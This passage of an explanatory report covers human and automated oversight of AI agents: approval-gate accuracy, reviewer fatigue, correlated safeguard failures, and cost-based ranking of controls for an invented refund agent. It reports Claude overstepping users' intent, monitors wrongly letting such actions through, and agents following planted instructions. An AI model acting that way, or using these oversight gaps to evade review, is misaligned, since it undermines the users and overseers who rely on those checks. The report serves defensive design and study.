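Sending the clerk only the 5% of actions labelled riskiest saves time without losing protection if that 5% includes all the harmful ones. If 20 of the 2,000 actions are harmful, she sees all 20 when the labels are perfect, but on average only one when they are random.

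Published tests fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter meant to block risky actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, the filter let 17% through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the filter had correctly flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan had a model label software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When he simulated a rule against each kind of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Sending the model's least confident labels to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model had given most of its wrong labels high confidence.

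If 17% of the 20 harmful refunds get a low-risk label and skip review, about 17 reach the clerk. With a plain prompt, the participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped 45% of the bad requests. At that rate, the clerk would stop about 8 of the original 20.

A systematic mistake is worse. Suppose the software files every change of email address under "account maintenance" and labels it low-risk. An attacker who notices this can keep taking over accounts by changing their email addresses. The clerk won't catch him, however carefully she reads her 100 cases, because none of his are among them.

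A more cautious filter would miss fewer overstepping actions but take up more of the reviewer's time. The first stage of Anthropic's filter, used alone, missed only 6.6% of overstepping actions. But it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones, compared with 0.4% for the complete filter. With 2,000 ordinary actions a day, the first stage alone would cause 170 needless reviews, and the complete filter would cause 8.

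For the refund agent, ordinary code can assign most labels from facts in the database, such as the amount, the destination of the money and whether the action changes a login detail. The clerk should also read 20 randomly chosen low-risk actions a day, which takes her 20 minutes and gives a sample of 300 in three working weeks.

### How readily do people approve?

Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these high rates don't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or want changes to them more often.

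A better test of human review is to plant a bad action and count how often reviewers stop it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

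Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own filter. The testers also worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so people protecting their own projects might do better. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some users remove the prompts altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Of the 16 participants in the *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) study, 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and three said they read them carefully. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review near a deadline. A company therefore shouldn't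 treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its staff trust the agent.

Yan asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these out-of-scope actions. Others first wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

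The 67% isn't strictly comparable with the 40%, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so those who answered it were more permissive. Some approvals probably also reflected what people wanted, since most were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. A refund clerk's preferences, however, don't determine whether a refund is correct, because the company sets the policy.

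### What helps a reviewer notice a bad action?

How the screen describes an action can make a large difference to whether human review works. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

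The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, with 20 assigned to each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about bad requests.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
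| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The study was exploratory and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the overall fall is large. For a suspicious refund, the clerk's screen might show "$900 to a bank account not on file; the customer paid $40." The company's software should write that sentence from the order and the tool call, without using the agent's explanation.

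Reviewers need to see the effect of an action, and many approval prompts don't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105. Of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically in 80, and the prompt showed a command instead of what it would do to the files in 31.

A clearer screen can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements, put a green check mark next to those the agent claimed to have met, and linked each requirement to the evidence. In a test with 12 people, accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6. The check marks may have contributed, since they also appeared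 next to requirements the agent had not met.

Reviewers' knowledge also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each and had a coding agent write the first version. In two of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults (39%). Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Confidence was a poor guide here too. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the fault.

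A company therefore can't measure how well its clerk is doing by asking her. It can add known bad refunds to her queue, with the payment software set never to pay them, and count how many she stops. Telling her the results might help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some or all of the increase. Seeing one obvious failure may also help, but the effect may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when an obvious failure came immediately before, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

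### Do a person and an AI decide better together?

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve its decisions, though companies often assume it does. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older AI that made predictions. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Their most useful finding, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. The overall loss is less certain than the average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way.

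Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the better of the two working alone, the person and AI together did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches the 2024 one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

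Combinations of humans and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause. In a refund team, code could compare the refund amount with the price paid while a clerk judges whether the customer's photograph shows a broken kettle. The clerk adds most when she knows or sees something that the software doesn't.

These averages aren't enough to decide whether to have an approval gate, because they measure performance and not the cost of particular mistakes. A clerk who wrongly delays ten $40 refunds and stops one $900 theft makes more errors than the agent would have made alone, but she leaves the company better off.

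### How often is a person involved in practice?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what agents do outside experiments. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step.

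The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, since manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. "Involved in some way" is much weaker than approval. But Anthropic's customers might have staff who review actions later, which the researchers couldn't see. The researchers looked at each call in isolation and couldn't tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make many calls count for more than agents that make few. Companies that use other models may behave differently.

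If 0.8% of the refund agent's 2,000 daily actions were irreversible, as in the study, a clerk could review all 16 in about an hour, at four minutes each. But the study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does in every case. Requiring review of every irreversible action would therefore send the clerk every case, including those where the agent only sends a polite reply.

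Anthropic also found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That fits the experiments on approval, but the findings don't show that live supervision catches more problems, because nobody counted how many interruptions prevented harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another was that Claude was slow.

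### Which actions deserve an approval gate?

Requiring human approval makes most sense when an action could have serious or irreversible consequences, is rare enough for someone to read each request properly, and is described well enough for that person to judge it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for the company's own coding agent, which runs low-risk everyday actions without interruption but stops for review before higher-risk ones. Technical limits restrict what the agent can reach in both cases.

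A rough calculation can set the threshold for reviewing refunds. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, the clerk catches half of those, and each review takes a minute of her time, which costs 67 cents. Reviewing a $40 refund then saves 20 cents on average, less than the review costs, while reviewing a $900 refund saves $4.50. Review breaks even at about $134, and the company could reasonably round up to $200 to allow for the customers' waiting time.

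| Proposed action | Suggested control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the original card | Credential limit, daily cap and sample review | There are too many to read, and each loss is small |
| Refund more than $200 | Approval gate | Such refunds are rare and costly |
| Refund to a new bank account | Block it and have the customer phone | The agent has little legitimate need to do this |
| Look up a customer's record | Limit the lookup to the sender's own record | Nobody can undo a disclosure, but lookups are too frequent to approve |
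| Change a customer's email address | Confirm with the old address | The customer can judge this better than a clerk |
| Correct 500 records at once | Approval of the plan, then live supervision | One decision covers many changes |

Technical limits can also replace many human approvals for agents that run code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that isolated execution cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

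A gate can also depend on what has already happened. Claude Code's filter hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The refund agent could pass a case to the clerk after three refused calls, at which point either an attacker is testing the agent or a rule is faulty.

The hospital should keep having a nurse read its assistant's drafts, but a wrong dose can be as hard to notice as the hidden faults in the programming study. The nurse therefore needs enough time and a reference dose on the screen, in addition to the automatic dose check.

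### Does a named reviewer mainly take the blame?

If clerks miss half of the bad refunds, then putting a clerk's name on every approval may do more to protect the company than its customers. When a bad refund gets through, the record shows that the clerk approved it, but not that she had forty seconds, a summary written by the agent and 800 more cases to read. The people who designed the queue can then blame her for the loss and leave the system as it was. In a related criticism, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that listing and summarising an agent's steps, the usual way of showing people its work, creates "an illusion of accountability" because it doesn't help people verify the result.

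This argument is strong against approval by a junior employee who can't change anything, but weaker against making someone accountable at all. The company could instead make the manager who sets the number of cases per clerk accountable, and that manager should be able to switch the agent off. They can explain a bad decision to a customer or regulator and fix its cause. The EU AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to reverse an output or stop the system. Naming the manager gives them a reason to measure how many errors the clerks miss, although it doesn't immediately catch any more of them.

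Appeals can catch mistakes that an approval gate misses. A clerk who approves payments never sees a refund that the agent wrongly refused, but the customer knows at once and has good reason to complain. Appeals also make better use of a reviewer's time than random checks. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, a clerk who reads 100 at random will find about one mistake at best. Customers mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so 100 appeals will probably contain many more mistakes. Even if the decision stands, the customer benefits from hearing a reason from someone with the authority to change it.

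Appeals still don't catch mistakes in a customer's favor, such as a $900 payment made in error, because the customer has no reason to appeal. They also don't catch mistakes that affect people without their knowledge. The gym member whom another customer's assistant removed from a waiting list could appeal only if the gym told her. The company should therefore notify customers whenever the refund agent changes their records, even if they never wrote in.

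## How can a team rank the work on a fixed budget?

Gates, alerts, checks and access limits all need time from the same few engineers. A team can compare them by estimating how much loss each would prevent in a year and dividing that by the cost of building it. The estimates will be rough, but the team can see from the calculation which ones affect the ranking.

### The method

1. List the ways the system could fail.
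2. Estimate the expected loss from each failure over a year, before adding any of the measures. If the refund agent would make 1,000 unauthorised payments a year, averaging $900, the expected loss is $900,000.
3. Estimate what share of each loss each measure would remove.
4. For each measure, add up the loss it would remove across all the failures and divide by its cost. Choose the measure with the highest result.
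5. Subtract the loss that this measure removes, and repeat step 4 for the others.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or when the best remaining measure costs more than it saves.

After several measures, the loss that remains from one failure is

remaining loss = expected loss × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

where s₁ is the share that one measure removes, s₂ the share that another removes, and so on. The shares multiply because a measure can only act on losses that the others let through. If access limits remove 70% of the $900,000, then $270,000 is left. An approval gate that stops 60% of bad payments removes $162,000 of that, leaving $108,000. Adding the two percentages would give 130%, which is impossible.

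Breaking the expected loss into smaller guesses can help. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure turns into harm, and the severity of the harm. A gate lowers the chance that a bad proposal becomes a payment, while a cap on refunds lowers the severity. Nobody has yet tested this formula against real losses.

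### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Each system's loss is for one year with none of the four measures in place.

| Yearly expected loss | Wrong answers | Disclosure | Unauthorised action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Account assistant | $120,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $520,000 |
| Refund agent | $100,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1,300,000 |

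An engineer-week costs $4,000, and each system has a budget of 12 weeks, or $48,000.

| Measure | Weeks | Cost | Share of wrong answers removed | Share of disclosure removed | Share of unauthorised action removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 5 | $20,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Output checks | 4 | $16,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Monitoring | 3 | $12,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Approval gate | 3 | $12,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

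For the drafting assistant, output checks would cost $16,000 and reduce losses by $23,000. Monitoring would cost $12,000 and reduce losses by $10,000, so it isn't worth building, and the other two measures do worse. The team should build only the output checks and leave the remaining eight weeks unused.

For the account assistant, access limits come first by a small margin, removing $12.00 of loss per dollar spent, compared with $11.25 for output checks. Once the limits are in place, output checks remove $6.75 per dollar and monitoring removes $4.67, so they rank second and third. The gate would at best break even.

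The refund agent needs a table, because its order changes as the team builds. Each figure is the loss removed per dollar spent.

| Measure | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | **45.8** | | |
| Access limits | 40.5 | **21.6** | |
| Monitoring | 29.2 | 15.5 | 6.2 |
| Output checks | 20.0 | 12.9 | **6.4** |

At the start, monitoring ranks well above output checks. But the gate, the access limits and monitoring all mainly reduce losses from unauthorised actions, and by the third choice little of that loss is left. Output checks then rank slightly above monitoring because they also catch wrong answers. A team that ranked the measures only once would have built monitoring instead.

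| System | Order | Weeks used | Loss before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Output checks | 4 | $50,000 → $27,000 |
| Account assistant | Access limits, output checks, monitoring | 12 | $520,000 → $137,600 |
| Refund agent | Approval gate, access limits, output checks | 12 | $1,300,000 → $215,400 |
| Refund agent with tired reviewers | Access limits, monitoring, output checks | 12 | $1,300,000 → $258,400 |

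The refund agent's team runs out of weeks before it can add monitoring, which would still remove about $52,000 of loss for $12,000. That is a good argument for a larger budget. If the same engineers look after the drafting assistant, they can use three of its eight spare weeks to add monitoring to the refund agent.

These figures count only one year of savings, but the team pays the building cost only once. With the output checks already in place, monitoring the drafting assistant would save about $16,000 over three years. That is more than the $12,000 cost of the monitoring, assuming it needs no upkeep.

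### What if the reviewers are tired?

In the last row of the table, tired clerks are assumed to stop only 30% of unauthorised actions instead of 60%. The gate's first-round figure then falls from 45.8 to 23.3, below the figures for access limits and monitoring. The team now chooses access limits, monitoring and output checks, in that order, which leaves no budget for the gate.

The gate ranks first only if it stops more than about 53% of unauthorised actions. In published experiments, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad actions they were shown, so a team can't assume that its own clerks will stop enough of them.

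### How much do the guesses matter?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. A team can also use them to see which disagreements are worth settling. If output checks removed 35% of the account assistant's disclosure losses instead of 30%, they would rank ahead of access limits. But the team would build both within 12 weeks either way, so settling that figure would only change which is finished a few weeks earlier. The disagreement about the refund agent's clerks is more important to settle because the answer determines whether the team builds the gate at all.

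Planting known bad refunds in a clerk's queue would help settle it, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If she stops 12 of 20, the best single estimate of her success rate is 60%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is only 39%. At the same success rate, she would need to see roughly 150 planted refunds before the lower limit passed 53%.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that a company credit a safeguard with the cautious estimate of its effectiveness or the planned figure, whichever is lower. By the paper's calculation, a safeguard that catches 29 out of 29 planted failures has shown that it stops at least 90% of such failures, and one that catches 59 out of 59 has shown at least 95%. These results apply only to the kinds of failure that the testers planted. They also don't measure how often those failures happen, so the expected loss remains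 a guess until the system has run for a while.

The rule is strict. A team that applied it to everything would tend to keep choosing the measures it had already tested, because new measures have little evidence behind them. The rule seems most useful for the one or two figures that decide the order.

### What is information worth?

The method measures the value of monitoring only by the losses it directly reduces. The team can also use monitoring to find out which of its guesses are wrong, and the method leaves out that benefit.

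Suppose the refund agent's team thinks the gate is equally likely to stop 60% or 30% of unauthorised actions. If the team has to choose now, it should build the gate, access limits and output checks, which leave an average loss of $247,800. If it could learn the true figure first, it would build the gate only if that figure was 60%, and the average loss would fall to $236,900. Learning the figure is therefore worth up to $10,900 in the first year, more than the cost of two and a half engineer-weeks.

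A trial on a mock screen might take only a few days. But it wouldn't show how much the clerk's attention fades after months of mostly harmless refunds, so the team would also need to plant test refunds in her real queue.

The same calculation can rule out a test that costs too much. In one of Srivastava's invented cases, a live pilot of a refund agent would cost $200,000, while even perfect information about the agent's value would be worth only $88,629.

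Estimating the value of a log is much harder, because the team doesn't know in advance what it will find. A practical compromise is to set up the basic record of tool calls and approvals before the ranking starts, and rank alerts and dashboards with the other measures. Splitting other measures helps too. For example, the limit on customer lookups may take one of the five weeks for access limits and prevent most of the disclosures.

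### When one measure needs another

If the screen at the approval gate takes its facts from monitoring records, the team has to build monitoring before the gate. Together, the two would remove $736,000 of loss for $24,000, or about $31 per dollar spent. Access limits alone remove more per dollar, so the order becomes access limits, monitoring, then the gate.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (2024) works with combinations of controls. The analyst writes down which controls require others, lists only the combinations that meet those requirements, and discards any that exceed the budget.

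Listing every combination also helps because choosing one measure at a time can miss a better set. Suppose there are no prerequisites and the gate stops 40% of unauthorised actions. A team choosing one measure at a time would pick access limits, monitoring and the gate, which leave a loss of $281,400. These take 11 of the 12 weeks, and no other measure fits into the last week. Replacing the gate with output checks uses all 12 weeks and reduces the loss to $258,400. Four measures have only 16 combinations, so a team can check them all in a spreadsheet.

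With a hundred possible measures, nobody can check every combination. Repeatedly adding the measure with the best value for money usually works well, but *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) notes that this method can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible result. A cheap measure with slightly better value can use up money needed for a much more valuable one. The standard remedy is to compare the final list with the best single measure the team could afford, and keep whichever saves more. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (2026) proves that this achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible result, provided that each measure adds less when others are already in place. The multiplication formula meets that condition.

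### Reviewers' wages

The three engineer-weeks cover only the gate's software, and someone also has to read the requests. If a clerk reviews 100 refunds a day at one minute each and earns $40 an hour, the gate costs about $24,300 a year to run. The team should subtract this from the gate's savings and leave the build estimate unchanged, because the clerk's hours don't use engineer-weeks. The gate's first-round figure falls only from 45.8 to 43.8, so the gate still ranks first.

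Reviewing all 2,000 of the agent's daily actions would cost the clerk's department about $487,000 a year in wages. The figure would be 5.3, the worst of the four, so the gate is good value only if software can pick out the risky requests.

Reviewing everything can also eliminate the savings that justify the system. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, an AI system saves $4 on each refund, but only $2 if a person has to approve it. The review costs $1.80 and the remaining mistakes cost 30 cents, so the company loses 10 cents per refund, and handling more refunds increases the loss.

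Other measures have running costs as well. Someone has to answer the alerts, and a model that checks outputs charges for every check.

### Checks that fail together

The multiplication formula assumes that safeguards fail independently. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad outputs would then miss 1% together. But if both tend to miss the same outputs, they could miss up to 10% together, and at 10% the second check would add nothing.

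Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two checks that each miss a share *p* with correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

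p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

so with *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.56, the two would miss about 6% together. A team that assumed 1% would expect a sixth of the losses it actually gets.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost no difference between leading models from one company and from several, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their errors. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were still correlated with those of models built specifically to make such decisions.

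Safeguards that work in really different ways can do much better. In the study of clinical agents' records, the fixed rules and the language models' vote together missed 3% of the planted faults, close to the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

A team can calculate a range for the remaining loss. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a separate and also untested framework, recommends assuming that two safeguards may fail together unless someone has shown otherwise. For the refund agent, the loss from unauthorised actions that remains after the gate, access limits and output checks is $86,400 if the three safeguards fail independently, and $270,000 if the gate and output checks catch nothing that the access limits miss.

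The team can narrow that range by testing the second safeguard only on what got past the first. For example, it can collect the bad refunds that the credential limit allows and see how many the clerk stops. Her success rate on all bad refunds isn't a substitute, because the credential limit would have blocked many of them before they reached her.

### Why expected loss misleads for rare catastrophes

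Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty lookup exposes the account assistant's whole customer database, at a cost of $50 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, the same as the drafting assistant's. Under this method, a company should refuse to pay $60,000 a year to remove the risk. But a company worth $10 million would not survive the loss, so an average over thousands of years is a poor guide for it.

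*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI deployment and cyber risk, treats expected loss as a lower bound on what a security risk costs an organisation with ordinary attitudes to risk. Most organisations would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, just as people pay more for house insurance than they get back in claims on average.

The estimate is also very weak. By Srivastava's figures in *R-BED*, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If each trial is a year, no company will ever have that evidence. Yet changing the estimated chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the expected loss from $500,000 to $5,000 and changes the whole ranking.

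Some harms also have no sensible dollar value. If a team assigned one to a patient's death and put it in the table, a low enough probability would justify doing nothing.

### Minimums, caps and the option not to deploy

The team doesn't rank measures that belong to a required minimum. The company might decide that every system that looks up private records must have a limit tied to the logged-in customer, and that a hospital assistant must have an automatic dose check. The team builds these first and ranks the rest for the remaining weeks. If the minimum uses up the whole budget, the budget is too small for that system.

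Minimums can grow into a long list that nobody questions, so it helps to calculate what each one costs. If a rule required full monitoring for the refund agent before anything else, the best remaining plan would leave $243,600 of expected loss instead of $215,400. The company may still want the rule, but it should know that the rule adds about $28,000 a year in expected loss.

A worst-case cap limits the damage without anyone having to estimate its probability. The refund agent normally pays out about $24,000 a day. If the payment software stops all refunds at $30,000 a day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for three days can take at most $90,000. He can also temporarily delay honest customers' refunds by using up the daily limit. For serious harms, *R-BED* recommends a related exercise in which the company describes a severe but plausible failure and asks whether it could withstand that failure.

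A company can also cap the expected loss. In Srivastava's other paper, an invented refund system handles 1,644 cases a day, and the company tolerates expected losses of up to $300,000 a year. The most valuable design, automated checks that pass difficult cases to a person, is worth about $2.01 million a year but exceeds the cap, with $333,000 of expected loss. Reducing the volume to 1,400 cases a day lowers the expected loss to $284,000 and the value to $1.71 million. The company gives up about $300,000 of value to remove about $50,000 of expected loss, which looks like a bad trade by the ranking method. The cap makes sense only if the company has a reason, such as a regulator or low reserves, to treat losses above $300,000 as worse than their dollar value. The cap also limits only the average loss, so a single year could still be far worse.

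Insurance can protect the company in that year. But Srivastava says in *R-BED* that a company shouldn't record transferred risk as reduced harm, because the insurer's payment doesn't restore a customer's privacy.

The remaining option is not to run the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the deploying organisation to decide whether its controls are good enough to run the system. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* finds that when losses from a breach are severe enough, it is best not to deploy the system. NIST recommends that organisations consider alternatives that don't use AI, and its reasons for switching a system off include risks that the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce.

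The refund agent's three measures cost $48,000 and leave an expected loss of $215,400, for a total of $263,400. If the agent saves less than that in its first year compared with clerks, counting the cost of the clerks' mistakes as part of the savings, the company would be better off with the clerks.

### How much security spending is too much?

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. They call the chance of a breach *v* and the loss it would cause *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance to *S(z, v)*. The company should choose the *z* that maximises

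(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

which is the loss prevented minus the money spent. The best point is where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss.

Suppose the account assistant's expected loss from disclosure is $400,000, and spending *z* dollars on security lowers the chance of a disclosure from *v* to *v* / (1 + *z* / 100,000). Spending $100,000 halves the expected loss to $200,000, so the total cost, including the spending, is $300,000. Spending $200,000 cuts the loss to about $133,000 but raises the total to about $333,000. The total is lowest at $100,000 of spending, a quarter of the original expected loss.

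Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of such curves, the best amount is never more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, and it may be much lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) adds that the most vulnerable information doesn't always deserve the most money. In its invented example, a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach gets more money than one of the same value with an 80% chance, because the first few million dollars reduce the higher risk so quickly that further spending would prevent little.

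The result assumes that the company cares only about average losses and that the chance and size of an attack don't depend on its defences. It also assumes that each extra dollar helps less than the one before and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. Mathematicians later extended the 37% limit to many more curves, but there are known exceptions.

- Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built a curve that satisfies the original conditions but makes it best to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he could get arbitrarily close to 100%. These curves fall almost to zero at a finite cost, as when a company can close a hole for good. If $390,000 would completely remove a $400,000 expected loss, spending nearly all of it is worthwhile.
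- Hausken had already found exceptions with other curves, including ones where the first dollars do little and later dollars do more. An approval system might work like this, because half a gate stops nothing.
- *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to spend. A defender may then do best to invest up to the full potential loss.

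In AI deployments, attackers often choose their targets and fixes often work all at once, so the 37% figure is useful mainly as a warning of possible overspending. The refund agent's $48,000 is under 4% of its expected loss, which doesn't suggest overspending. A proposal to spend $30,000 against the drafting assistant's expected loss of $50,000 would be worth reviewing.

The losses in the formula may also be too low. A company counts its own fines, refunds and lost customers, but a disclosure mostly hurts the people whose records leak. Gordon and his colleagues later extended the model to include losses to others, which raises the amount that is best for society to spend. For the account assistant, omitting those losses could make access limits look far less urgent than they are.

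### When to rank again

*CENTRY* (2026) points out that a model's risk can change with the data, the model itself or the conditions of use. Four kinds of event should prompt a new ranking.

| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| A new tool or data source | Losses from failures that were impossible before, and whether the existing limits cover the new access |
| A model change, including one by the vendor | How often the system gives wrong answers or follows planted instructions, and how well the output checks catch them |
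| Growth in users | Every yearly loss, and the share removed by anything with a fixed capacity |
| An incident or near miss | How often that failure happens, and the share removed by the measure that should have stopped it |

The new ranking starts from the safeguards the team already has. Suppose the account assistant already has access limits, output checks and monitoring when the team adds the tool for changing email addresses. Before the change, an approval gate would have saved only $4,800 a year, too little to justify its $12,000 cost. If the new tool adds $200,000 of expected loss from unauthorised actions, and the existing safeguards reduce that loss as estimated, the gate would save about $25,000 and is now worth building. If the existing access limits don't cover the new tool, the gate would save about $72,000, though extending the limits may be better.

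A safeguard that used to work can fail as the number of cases grows. In Srivastava's refund example, reviewers can read 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the bad ones they read. They read every case when there are 300 a day. When the number grows about fivefold, to 1,644, they read only about a third and so stop only 31% of the bad cases. The expected loss rises about twenty-fivefold, from $33,000 to $828,000 a year.

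A team can change the model without repeating every test. *R-BED* proposes recording which parts of the system each test result depends on. A new model would then invalidate earlier tests of the model's answers, but a test showing that the payment software rejects refunds above the purchase price would still count. Srivastava admits that his rules don't cover the combined effect of many small changes, so a team should also set an expiry date for test results.

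The team should review its safeguards soon after an attack, without waiting for the next scheduled review. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that cyberattacks come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness. In the paper's simulations, a company that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did better than one that kept to a fixed plan. If the refund agent's credential limit blocks a $900 refund on Monday, the company has lost nothing, but attackers may try the same trick a hundred times by Friday. The team should check that same week whether the limit would stop every variation of the trick.

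## Which orders have been recommended, and do they agree?

A team that doesn't trust its own estimates can start from a published order. Most published orders begin by limiting what a system can access. But they were written for different systems, and none is based on much data about which order works best.

### First controls for common systems

Natanzi and Tang match common kinds of system with the controls to build first. Four of their rows cover most of what companies run.

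| System | Priority | First controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without tools | Medium | Abuse monitoring, adjusting what the model refuses, rate limits, filters for harmful text |
| Assistant that searches private company documents | High | Access control before the search, labels showing where each document came from, keeping documents apart from instructions, logs |
| Coding assistant with a command line | High | Sandbox, least privilege, approval of commands, rules about which code to trust |
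| Email, calendar or browser agent | High | Narrow tools, human confirmation, careful handling of outsiders' text, logs of each action |

The refund agent belongs in the last row. The account assistant fits the second, because customer records raise the same problem as private documents. The drafting assistant doesn't fit any row. It has no tools, like the chatbot, but the chatbot's controls are mostly for abuse by strangers, and only staff use the drafting assistant.

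Natanzi and Tang argue that a team shouldn't rank weaknesses by how often an attack succeeds. An attack that usually works on an isolated chatbot may matter less than one that rarely works on an agent with access to private email. They would instead consider how exposed the system is, how easy the attack is, how much harm it would do, how mature the defences are, and how well the organisation could reconstruct what happened. They write this as a formula, R = *f*(E, F, I, D, O), but don't say what *f* is, so two teams that agree on all five inputs could still rank the weaknesses differently.

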